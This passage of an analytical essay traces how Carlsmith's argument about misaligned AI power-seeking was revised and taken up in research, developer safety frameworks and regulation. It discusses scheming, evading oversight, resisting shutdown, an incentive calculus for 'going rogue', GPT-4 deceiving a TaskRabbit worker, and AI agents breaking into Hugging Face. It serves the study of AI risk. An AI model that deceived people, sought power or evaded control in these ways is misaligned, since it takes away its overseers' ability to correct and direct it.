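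Carlsmith didn't frame the report in terms of utility functions, but he concedes to Soares that he expects similar assumptions are "sneaking in at various points". A reader who finds it obvious that planning leads to power-seeking may still be picturing a maximizer.

### The chain of premises

The premises of the APS argument are easier to dispute separately than those of the maximizer argument. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy can reject the third premise and accept the rest. Soares objects that splitting an argument into many premises tends to make the final probability too low, which he calls the "multi-stage fallacy". A cautious reader who assigns about 50 percent to each of six premises gets a final probability of about 1.6 percent, while the same reader would get about 12.5 percent with three premises.

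Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier premises as given. Soares worries that people don't adjust enough for this. If the first few surprising premises turn out to be true, whatever made them true probably makes the later ones likely as well. His own rough estimates were 77 percent for a three-premise version and 69 percent for the six-premise one, and he suspected that he had made the same mistake.

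Carlsmith replies that some claims do have many independent parts, such as the prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. The task is to divide an argument into as many parts as it actually has.

Carlsmith's separation of the premise about high-impact failures from the premise about disempowerment depends on rejecting the older picture. Soares thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, because a small improvement in thinking can greatly increase what it achieves. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. If capability jumps in this way, the two premises will usually be true together. Carlsmith was sympathetic and considered revising his estimate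 to reflect a closer connection between them. Splitting the argument is still useful, but the two premises are largely separate only if capability rises gradually.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, worried about its framing. Carlsmith asks how likely a catastrophe is, whereas Lifland would also ask how likely people are to reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity. He compared this to thinking about winning positions in a board game. The difference matters when there are many developers. If each of 20 developers independently has a 95 percent chance of never deploying such a system, the chance that all 20 avoid it is only about 36 percent.

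Carlsmith thought asking about the best outcomes would bring in too many other problems, such as people misusing aligned AI. But he agreed that the report could say more clearly that such a state might be necessary. Lifland's point doesn't require a superintelligent maximizer, and it fits with Carlsmith's interest in the combined effect of many systems.

### The older picture revised

The older picture survives in *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticized its neglect of tools in 2012. Rob Bensinger, Soares, Yudkowsky and their coauthors still focus on superintelligence, which they define as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, and they still expect AI systems to speed up their own improvement. They believe that building superintelligence with anything like current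 methods would lead to human extinction.

Their main argument for goal-oriented behavior now starts from what long projects require, rather than from utility functions or circular preferences. They define goal-oriented behavior as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, and argue that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing. Plans keep going wrong in a large and surprising world, so a system that completes a long project has to be able to adapt and keep trying. They suggest that ChatGPT seemed to lack goals for the same reason that it was bad at large engineering projects.

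MIRI also moves away from the scenario in which a superintelligence carries out a badly worded request. It thinks developers are very far from being able to give a superintelligence any particular goal, even a flawed one. In its view, training would instead produce goals that nobody chose, which is close to Carlsmith's account of how training can go wrong.

The argument about long tasks is a better reply to Grace than the coherence arguments, because customers do want AI to finish long projects. But a system can persist at a task without resisting the people in charge of it. A construction company may spend ten years on a tunnel and overcome hundreds of obstacles, yet most of its engineers would stop work if the client canceled the contract. MIRI would expect a superintelligence to treat the cancellation as another obstacle. That expectation depends on an assumption about the system's goals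 as well as its persistence.

MIRI's example of goal-oriented behavior is Stockfish, the leading chess program. It always plays to win, and it changes its plans at once when they are blocked. But its model, like AlphaGo's, contains only the board, so it does nothing to stop anyone from closing it mid-game. MIRI can assume a broader understanding because it is discussing a system that surpasses humans in everything. Carlsmith's definition also covers much weaker systems, so he has to state that understanding as a condition.

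## How later research, testing and regulation used the concepts

Researchers who took up Carlsmith's argument after 2021 mostly kept the idea of misaligned power-seeking but rewrote the definition of the systems that might show it. Some seemingly minor changes in wording alter which systems the definition covers.

### Restatements by other researchers

The *Threat Model Literature Review*, published by safety researchers at DeepMind in 2022, compared several accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. It classified each account by the technical cause of the misalignment and the path to catastrophe. The two technical causes are specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere, as the CoinRun agent did. The path is either misaligned power-seeking or the interaction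 of multiple systems.

The DeepMind group put Carlsmith's report in the same class as the second story in Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*, Cotra's account of training with human feedback and Ngo's account of deep learning. In this class, both technical causes can contribute, and the path is misaligned power-seeking. The group concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest. Agreement about misaligned power-seeking doesn't show that the others borrowed Carlsmith's definition. Christiano wrote two years before it existed, and Cotra and Ngo relied on situational awareness instead. In *cheat sheet of ai x risk*, an intern at EffiSciences objects that the classification misses differences between the technical causes in some of the accounts.

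The review borrows the APS definition directly, with one small change. It defines advanced capability as outperforming the best humans at some set of "important tasks", whereas Carlsmith requires tasks that grant significant power. A system that read X-rays better than any doctor would meet the review's condition but probably not his. The change may only be meant to shorten the definition, since the review keeps his examples. But leaving out power makes the required capabilities vaguer, and the review already describes them as "a bit vague".

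The DeepMind researchers judged each account by how well it helped them choose research projects. They found Carlsmith's report weak by this measure because it doesn't explain how developers would arrive at an APS system. Shah's own account, first published in the review, does explain this. He imagines a very simple form of training that makes a small random change to a neural network, keeps the change if the network does better at its task, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Real training is far more efficient, but he expects it to have similar safety properties.

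Shah thinks such a search would find something close to a program that generates every possible plan, predicts the consequences of each with a model of the world, scores those consequences, and executes the plan with the highest score. This is a pure form of agentic planning. No computer could consider every plan, so the learned program would only approximate this one, and the review calls the nature of the approximation a key uncertainty. Carlsmith's "close enough" standard doesn't specify the nature of the approximation either.

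Hadshar changed the conditions more. She compared Carlsmith's premises with her own claims in a table and noted that they are closely related but not identical. Her capability condition requires a system to do many important tasks at or above human level, which is more breadth but less skill than Carlsmith requires. She treats agentic planning as another name for goal-directedness, which she defines as pursuing goals consistently over long periods, whereas Carlsmith counts a system that plans a single action. She also replaces strategic awareness with situational awareness, perhaps because she was reviewing evidence and researchers had tested language models for situational awareness by 2023.

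She found strong evidence of specification gaming but more speculative evidence of goal misgeneralization. All the examples of goal misgeneralization came from demonstrations, and she pointed out that a wrong goal often makes a system perform badly. For example, a program that learned to recognize skin cancer by the rulers in the photographs would fail on more varied images, so people would be unlikely to deploy it. A dangerous goal has to be close enough to the intended one for the system to pass testing, yet still lead to extreme behavior later.

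Hadshar found the theoretical case for power-seeking strong but the empirical evidence weak, so her overall verdict was "concerning but inconclusive". The six researchers she interviewed all worked on existential risk from AI, and none was a skeptic. She knew of no public example of misaligned power-seeking by an AI system. Since the intrusion into Hugging Face, it is no longer safe to say that no such example exists.

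80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, rewrote the definition for general readers. Its 2022 profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, drew on Carlsmith's report and described systems that plan well, have excellent strategic awareness and have highly advanced capabilities. Its 2025 profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, refers instead to long-term goals and situational awareness. Hadshar made the same two substitutions, but the profile may not have taken them from her.

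In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini use Carlsmith's work to set out what they call the Problem of Power-Seeking. They ask why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why this could be catastrophic and why people would build such systems anyway. They credit Carlsmith with the point that the argument needs no unified notion of general intelligence, only high capability at tasks useful for gaining power, which they suggest calling "supercapability".

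However, they use the word for systems with "radically greater cognitive powers than the smartest humans", so they combine Carlsmith's kind of task with a threshold closer to the older one. They also give two ways weaker systems could gain power. Capable systems could become very numerous because software is easy to copy, or people could voluntarily give them power, for example by letting them control military drones.

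Bales and colleagues treat agentic planning as roughly the same as having goals and do not make strategic awareness a separate condition. Like Thorstad, they point out that a claim about most possible goals may not apply to the goals real systems develop. They also report an objection by the legal scholar Peter Salib to counting self-improvement among the usual subgoals. He argues that a system may avoid improving itself because of the risk if it can't control the goals of its improved successor.

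In the shorter version of his report, Carlsmith replaced the acronym with "relevantly powerful and agentic" AI systems, which is easier to read but doesn't mention strategic awareness. Thorstad takes the premises from that version but makes each one a separate claim instead of taking the earlier premises as given. This makes it easier to ask whether a particular premise is true, but we can multiply the probabilities of the claims only if they are independent.

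| Version | Capability | Planning | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Beats the best humans at some tasks that grant power | Makes and executes plans for objectives, using models of the world | Represents the effects of having power |
| DeepMind's review, 2022 | Beats the best humans at some important tasks | Same as Carlsmith | Same as Carlsmith |
| Hadshar, 2023 | Does many important tasks at or above human level | Pursues goals consistently over long periods | Knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment |
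| Bales and colleagues, 2024 | Highly capable at tasks useful for gaining power | Has goals | No separate condition |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | Highly advanced capabilities | Has long-term goals and makes complex plans | Understands itself and the world around it |

The substitutions can change which systems the definition covers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face for a task that lasted days, so a definition that requires long-term goals might exclude them. The military planner that doesn't know it is a program meets Carlsmith's awareness condition but not Hadshar's.

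### From three properties to a choice

Carlsmith also revised the conditions. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he considers systems that perform well in training because this will help them, or other AI systems, gain power later. Such a system has to meet three conditions that an APS system doesn't have to meet: it has situational awareness, it cares about what happens after the current stretch of training ends, and it judges that scoring well is a good way to gain power.

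Carlsmith returned to the general case in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He complains that arguments for AI risk tend to move quickly from abstract properties, such as goal-directedness, to the conclusion that a system will try to take over. In a footnote, he calls his 2021 report "somewhat guilty" of this and names Garfinkel, Gallow and Thorstad among those who had raised similar objections. He adds that his 2021 thinking already took into account how a system would weigh costs and benefits. His comparison between founding a billion-dollar company and picking up a billion-dollar check supports this, but the APS definition did not include that weighing.

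Carlsmith published a fuller version in February 2025 as *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* He now writes of "rogue behavior", which means seeking to gain and maintain power in problematic and unintended ways. For the central kind of rogue behavior, he sets out three groups of conditions:

- Agency: the system can plan, its planning drives its behavior in the case at hand, it carries out the plan it chose, and the plans it considers include going rogue.
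- Motivation: the system cares about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and use it.
- Incentives: given the system's options and everything it cares about, going rogue is its best choice.

The table shows where each part of the APS definition went.

| 2021 condition | Place in the 2025 scheme |
|---|---|
| Agentic planning | Agency, plus the part of motivation that concerns caring about outcomes |
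| Strategic awareness | Agency, as something a system needs before it can consider going rogue |
| Advanced capability | Incentives, because skill affects which options a system has and how likely they are to succeed |
| No counterpart | A long enough time horizon, and an overall preference for going rogue |

The new scheme separates the ability to plan from behavior that results from planning. A separate condition now addresses Carlsmith's earlier example of a language model that writes a business plan without trying to make the business succeed. He also requires the system to follow through on its plans, which people often fail to do when they resolve to go to the gym every day.

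Carlsmith also distinguishes knowing about power from considering a plan to take it. An employee may never have thought of embezzling from her company, but that makes little difference if she would reject the idea as soon as it occurred to her. A sociopath who feels no guilt, however, might overlook how easily he could rob his elderly neighbor. Carlsmith finds relying on this second kind of omission more worrying, because safety would then depend on a superintelligent system continuing to make mistakes by its own standards.

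The APS definition did not include a time horizon. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would be useful. Carlsmith doesn't set a fixed minimum, because the time required depends on how quickly a system can gain and use power. When he writes about dangerous agents, he has in mind systems that pursue real-world objectives over more than about a month. He thinks many commercial tasks are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking, but that a task like growing a company over five years is long enough.

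Systems could also acquire longer-term goals than anyone intended. For example, a system trained to be harmless might learn to minimize harm even in the distant future.

### When going rogue is worthwhile

Carlsmith illustrates the incentive conditions with the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false identity. Her choice depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

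We can write a simplified version of her decision as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability of success, *A* the value of having the money, *I* the cost to her of lying and stealing to get it, *F* the cost of failure and *N* the value of keeping her job as it is. Stealing is her better option if

*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*

Suppose *A* is 10, *I* is 3, *F* is 8 and *N* is 2. With an even chance of success, the left side is −0.5, which is less than *N*, so she stays honest. Stealing becomes the better option once her chance of success exceeds two thirds. But if lying and stealing bother her so much that *I* is 9, even certain success is worth only 1, so she won't steal however good she is at hacking.

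The numbers are invented, and Carlsmith doesn't assume that AI systems strictly calculate expected values. But the example shows why he could no longer treat advanced capability as a fixed threshold, since the same skill might lead one system to seek power but not another.

The example also shows why older arguments didn't need most of this analysis. If a superintelligent system is almost certain to succeed, *F* hardly matters. If it has very many routes to power, it can probably find one it doesn't mind taking, so *I* is close to zero. That leaves only the comparison between *A* and *N*, so a slight benefit from ruling the world is enough to make seeking power worthwhile.

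If takeover is not assumed to be easy, a system may well have more reason not to attempt it. Carlsmith considers Bostrom's example of a system that takes over the world to make extra sure that it has made a single paperclip. He says the plan would look less appealing if the attempt had even a 1 percent chance of getting that paperclip destroyed. If taking over raised the system's confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, for example, the gain would be 0.09 percentage points, less than a tenth of that risk.

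The kind of power available also matters. You might accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom as a gift, but if you could take it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons, you would get only a wasteland.

Readers of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* disagreed about how reassuring this was. One argued that even an easy takeover might not be worthwhile, because an AI system that wanted paperclips could sell its labor, buy a huge number of them lawfully and avoid a war. Another replied that takeovers need not be violent or illegal, since AI systems could spread a new ideology or persuade politicians to legalize something disastrous. A third expected such systems to place almost no value on the peaceful alternative and to choose plans that look harmless but give them an advantage later.

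The third objection seems the most serious, because it casts doubt on whether developers can raise *N* at all. The framework doesn't settle this, but it does show that predicting power-seeking involves estimating what the system would get by cooperating, which the APS definition did not require.

### Control over motives and options

In 2021, Carlsmith divided the task of achieving practical PS-alignment into work on a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances. He now uses the terms "motivation control" and "option control". Motivation control corresponds to work on objectives. Option control combines work on capabilities and circumstances, since a system's options depend on its abilities, its environment and what it believes about both.

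Carlsmith thinks discussions of alignment focus too much on two extremes. At one, developers try to build a system they could trust with any amount of power, as in Yudkowsky's omnipotence test. At the other, they try to stay safe even if the system has the worst possible motives. People usually rely on something in between. Few people would be trustworthy with unlimited power, and a society prevents theft partly by teaching children that it is wrong and partly by making it difficult.

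He also requires that developers get the main benefits of a superintelligent agent's abilities. A computer that never does anything is practically PS-aligned, but it would not solve the alignment problem as he now defines it. This requirement makes the safety problem harder, because a system that runs a company needs real options and can't be averse to every kind of power.

The 2025 essay also describes more precisely how multiple AI systems could take power together. Carlsmith calls a situation a "global vulnerability condition" if humanity's continued control depends on AI systems not choosing to seek power, on people's efforts to restrict their options, or on both. One system might be able to take over alone, several might have to cooperate, or many might separately stop obeying people. In the last two cases, anyone arguing that a takeover could happen has to explain why all the relevant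 systems are misaligned and, if they cooperate, why they prefer a deal with each other to a deal with humans.

For this purpose, he suggests counting each running copy of a model as a separate AI. By that count, the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were separate AIs engaged in coordinated power-seeking, though nearly all were copies of one model. Copies are likely to share the same flaws, so 700 of them give much less protection than 700 independently designed systems would.

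### The problem as Carlsmith stated it in late 2025

*Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) reduces the problem to two claims: that superintelligent AI agents might become powerful enough to disempower humanity, and that they might be motivated to do so. Carlsmith gave the talk at the University of Texas at Austin in September. The following November, he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, according to an essay listed on *Joe Carlsmith Audio*.

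The talk returns to the older picture in one respect: it considers agents that are vastly better than humans at almost any cognitive task, whereas his 2021 threshold was well below superintelligence. This makes the first claim easier to defend once such agents exist, but less informative about a system that is superb only at hacking. In the February essay, he still expects incentives to matter for weaker systems, partly because developers may use those systems to help make stronger ones safe.

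He also told the audience that by catastrophe he meant a recognizable and probably violent event, like a robot rebellion, rather than gradual disempowerment. He still doesn't assume that a single system takes over or that all the systems cooperate. He compared them to humans, who gained power over chimpanzees without any one person or a common plan bringing it about. A listener objected that humans never rose up against the chimpanzees in one event, and he agreed that the comparison has many limits. It fits poorly with a catastrophe he had just likened to a rebellion.

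Carlsmith also introduced the term "dangerous input" for a situation in which an AI could choose actions with a real chance of permanently disempowering everyone. "Input" now means the system's whole environment and the options it offers, whereas in 2021 it meant information that arrived through the channels its designers intended. The new usage fits agents better, because an unlocked server can affect what an agent does as much as a prompt can.

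Practical PS-alignment can rule out even a police robot's wrongful restraint of one person. The talk sets a narrower standard, requiring only that systems reject the option of disempowering humanity when given dangerous inputs. But the first failure could be irreversible, so developers can't learn from it. They have to infer how a system will behave on dangerous inputs from its behavior on safe ones.

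One listener asked whether planning was necessary, since an agent that moved at random might gradually accumulate power if the environment favored it. Carlsmith replied that his conditions describe the central concern, but that something similar could happen without all of them. He would presumably say the same about the APS definition.

### What developers measure

The section on "risky emergent behaviors" in OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 expresses concern about models that make and act on long-term plans, "accrue power and resources" and behave in increasingly agentic ways. It cites Carlsmith's report and work by Omohundro, Bostrom and Turner on the dangers of power-seeking, but it doesn't adopt the APS definition or include a separate condition for strategic awareness.

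The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, examined early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI. It found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources without help. In one test, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

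The testers were investigating what the model could do, so the exchange is evidence that the model can deceive. It is only weak evidence that the model would seek power against its designers' wishes, as Carlsmith's concept requires. Later company documents often assess ability and inclination separately.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to assessing what Carlsmith meant by strategic awareness. It defines levels of "instrumental reasoning". At the first level, a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". This level requires more than strategic awareness in one way, because the model must also be able to evade oversight. But a model could have the necessary stealth without representing the effects of having power over people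 in general.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and treats long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as research areas. OpenAI's 2026 documents on GPT-6 Astra add measurements of evaluation awareness and tests of whether the model attacks unauthorized targets. Together with outside tests, this work covers some parts of Carlsmith's argument far more thoroughly than others.

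| Concept | Closest assessment by 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking | Concerns what a model can do to hardened targets, without comparing it to the best humans |
| Agentic planning | METR's time horizons | Measure the length of tasks a model completes, not how it chooses its actions |
| Strategic awareness | Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels | Combine situational awareness with stealth |
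| Misaligned power-seeking | OpenAI's tests of attacks beyond a permitted target | Cover only one kind of power-seeking |

The frameworks also use capabilities differently from Carlsmith, who needs all three properties in one system because his argument concerns what the system might do for its own objectives. Developers also have to consider misuse by customers, so a model's hacking skill alone can be a reason for restrictions, even if the model never pursues anything its user didn't ask for. A capability threshold is therefore useful against misuse, but crossing it is little evidence that a model would turn against its users or developers.

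### Long-term planners and loss of control in regulation

Policymakers speak of "loss of control" more often than of misaligned power-seeking. Hadshar notes that the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit treated misuse and loss of control as the two main dangers. She classifies misaligned power-seeking as a kind of loss of control.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, which Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024, is the proposal closest to a rule about APS systems. It singles out "long-term planning agents", algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". Like Carlsmith's agentic planners, these systems choose actions by their expected outcomes. The definition adds a time horizon, which Carlsmith's lacked, but it covers only systems designed to plan this way, while he also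 worries about systems that learn to plan without anyone intending it.

Cohen and colleagues reason mainly from how reward affects an advanced agent. A system that tries to maximize its reward has an incentive to take control away from people who can withhold that reward. Safety tests might not reveal this incentive, because the system could recognize that it is being tested, and a test that gave it a real opportunity to escape might be too dangerous to run. They therefore propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and having governments control the resources needed to build them.

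Cohen and colleagues' proposal also makes capability a condition, so a long-term planner that only schedules deliveries would remain legal. Strategic awareness is not a separate condition, though regulators could perhaps infer it from capability, since a system able to escape human control must understand something about power. Carlsmith would rely less on a system's type when regulating it, because his concept of practical PS-alignment allows that people could use a dangerous planner safely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that testing could show a particular planner to be safe.

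Companies can sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and names loss of control as one of four risks that companies must assess. The chapter describes this risk broadly, as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

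The code then lists, separately, the capabilities and propensities of a model that could contribute to such risks. The capabilities include long-term planning, forecasting, strategizing, operating autonomously, evading human oversight and "self-reasoning", which is the ability to reason about itself and its environment or to detect that someone is testing it. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, resistance to goal modification, "power-seeking" and a tendency to hallucinate, though the last has little to do with Carlsmith's argument.

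Nearly every part of the APS argument has some counterpart in the code, but the code doesn't combine them into a claim that a system that can plan and has the right knowledge should be expected to seek power. Companies have to consider each item as a possible source of risk. This suits a regulation, because a company can't avoid the assessment by showing that its model lacks one property, but the list gives little guidance about which combinations are most dangerous. The shared vocabulary isn't evidence that the drafters took the list from Carlsmith, since many researchers were using these terms by 2025.

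The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote under the direction of Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as an outcome in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The report judges that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas, including autonomous operation. It appeared in February, before the intrusion into Hugging Face. Control failed in that incident, but only temporarily, because people were able to cut off the agents' access.

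The definition of loss of control covers more than misaligned power-seeking. The report's 2025 edition distinguished "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine people's control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate decisions to systems too complex or too trusted for anyone to supervise properly. The active kind is close to Carlsmith's concern, but it included systems that undermine control because somebody instructed or designed them to, while he requires behavior that the designers didn't intend.

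*Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk by Ngo, removes the boundary between misuse and misalignment. It defines a "misaligned coalition" as a group of humans and AI systems trying to seize power in illegitimate ways, with terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations among its examples. Like Carlsmith's concept, this definition centers on power-seeking, but it depends on whether the attempt is legitimate rather than whether designers intended it. It would therefore cover an intelligence agency that used perfectly obedient AI to seize a country, which Carlsmith's would not. A regulator who used Ngo's definition would have to decide which ways of gaining power are legitimate, a judgment Carlsmith's definition doesn't require.
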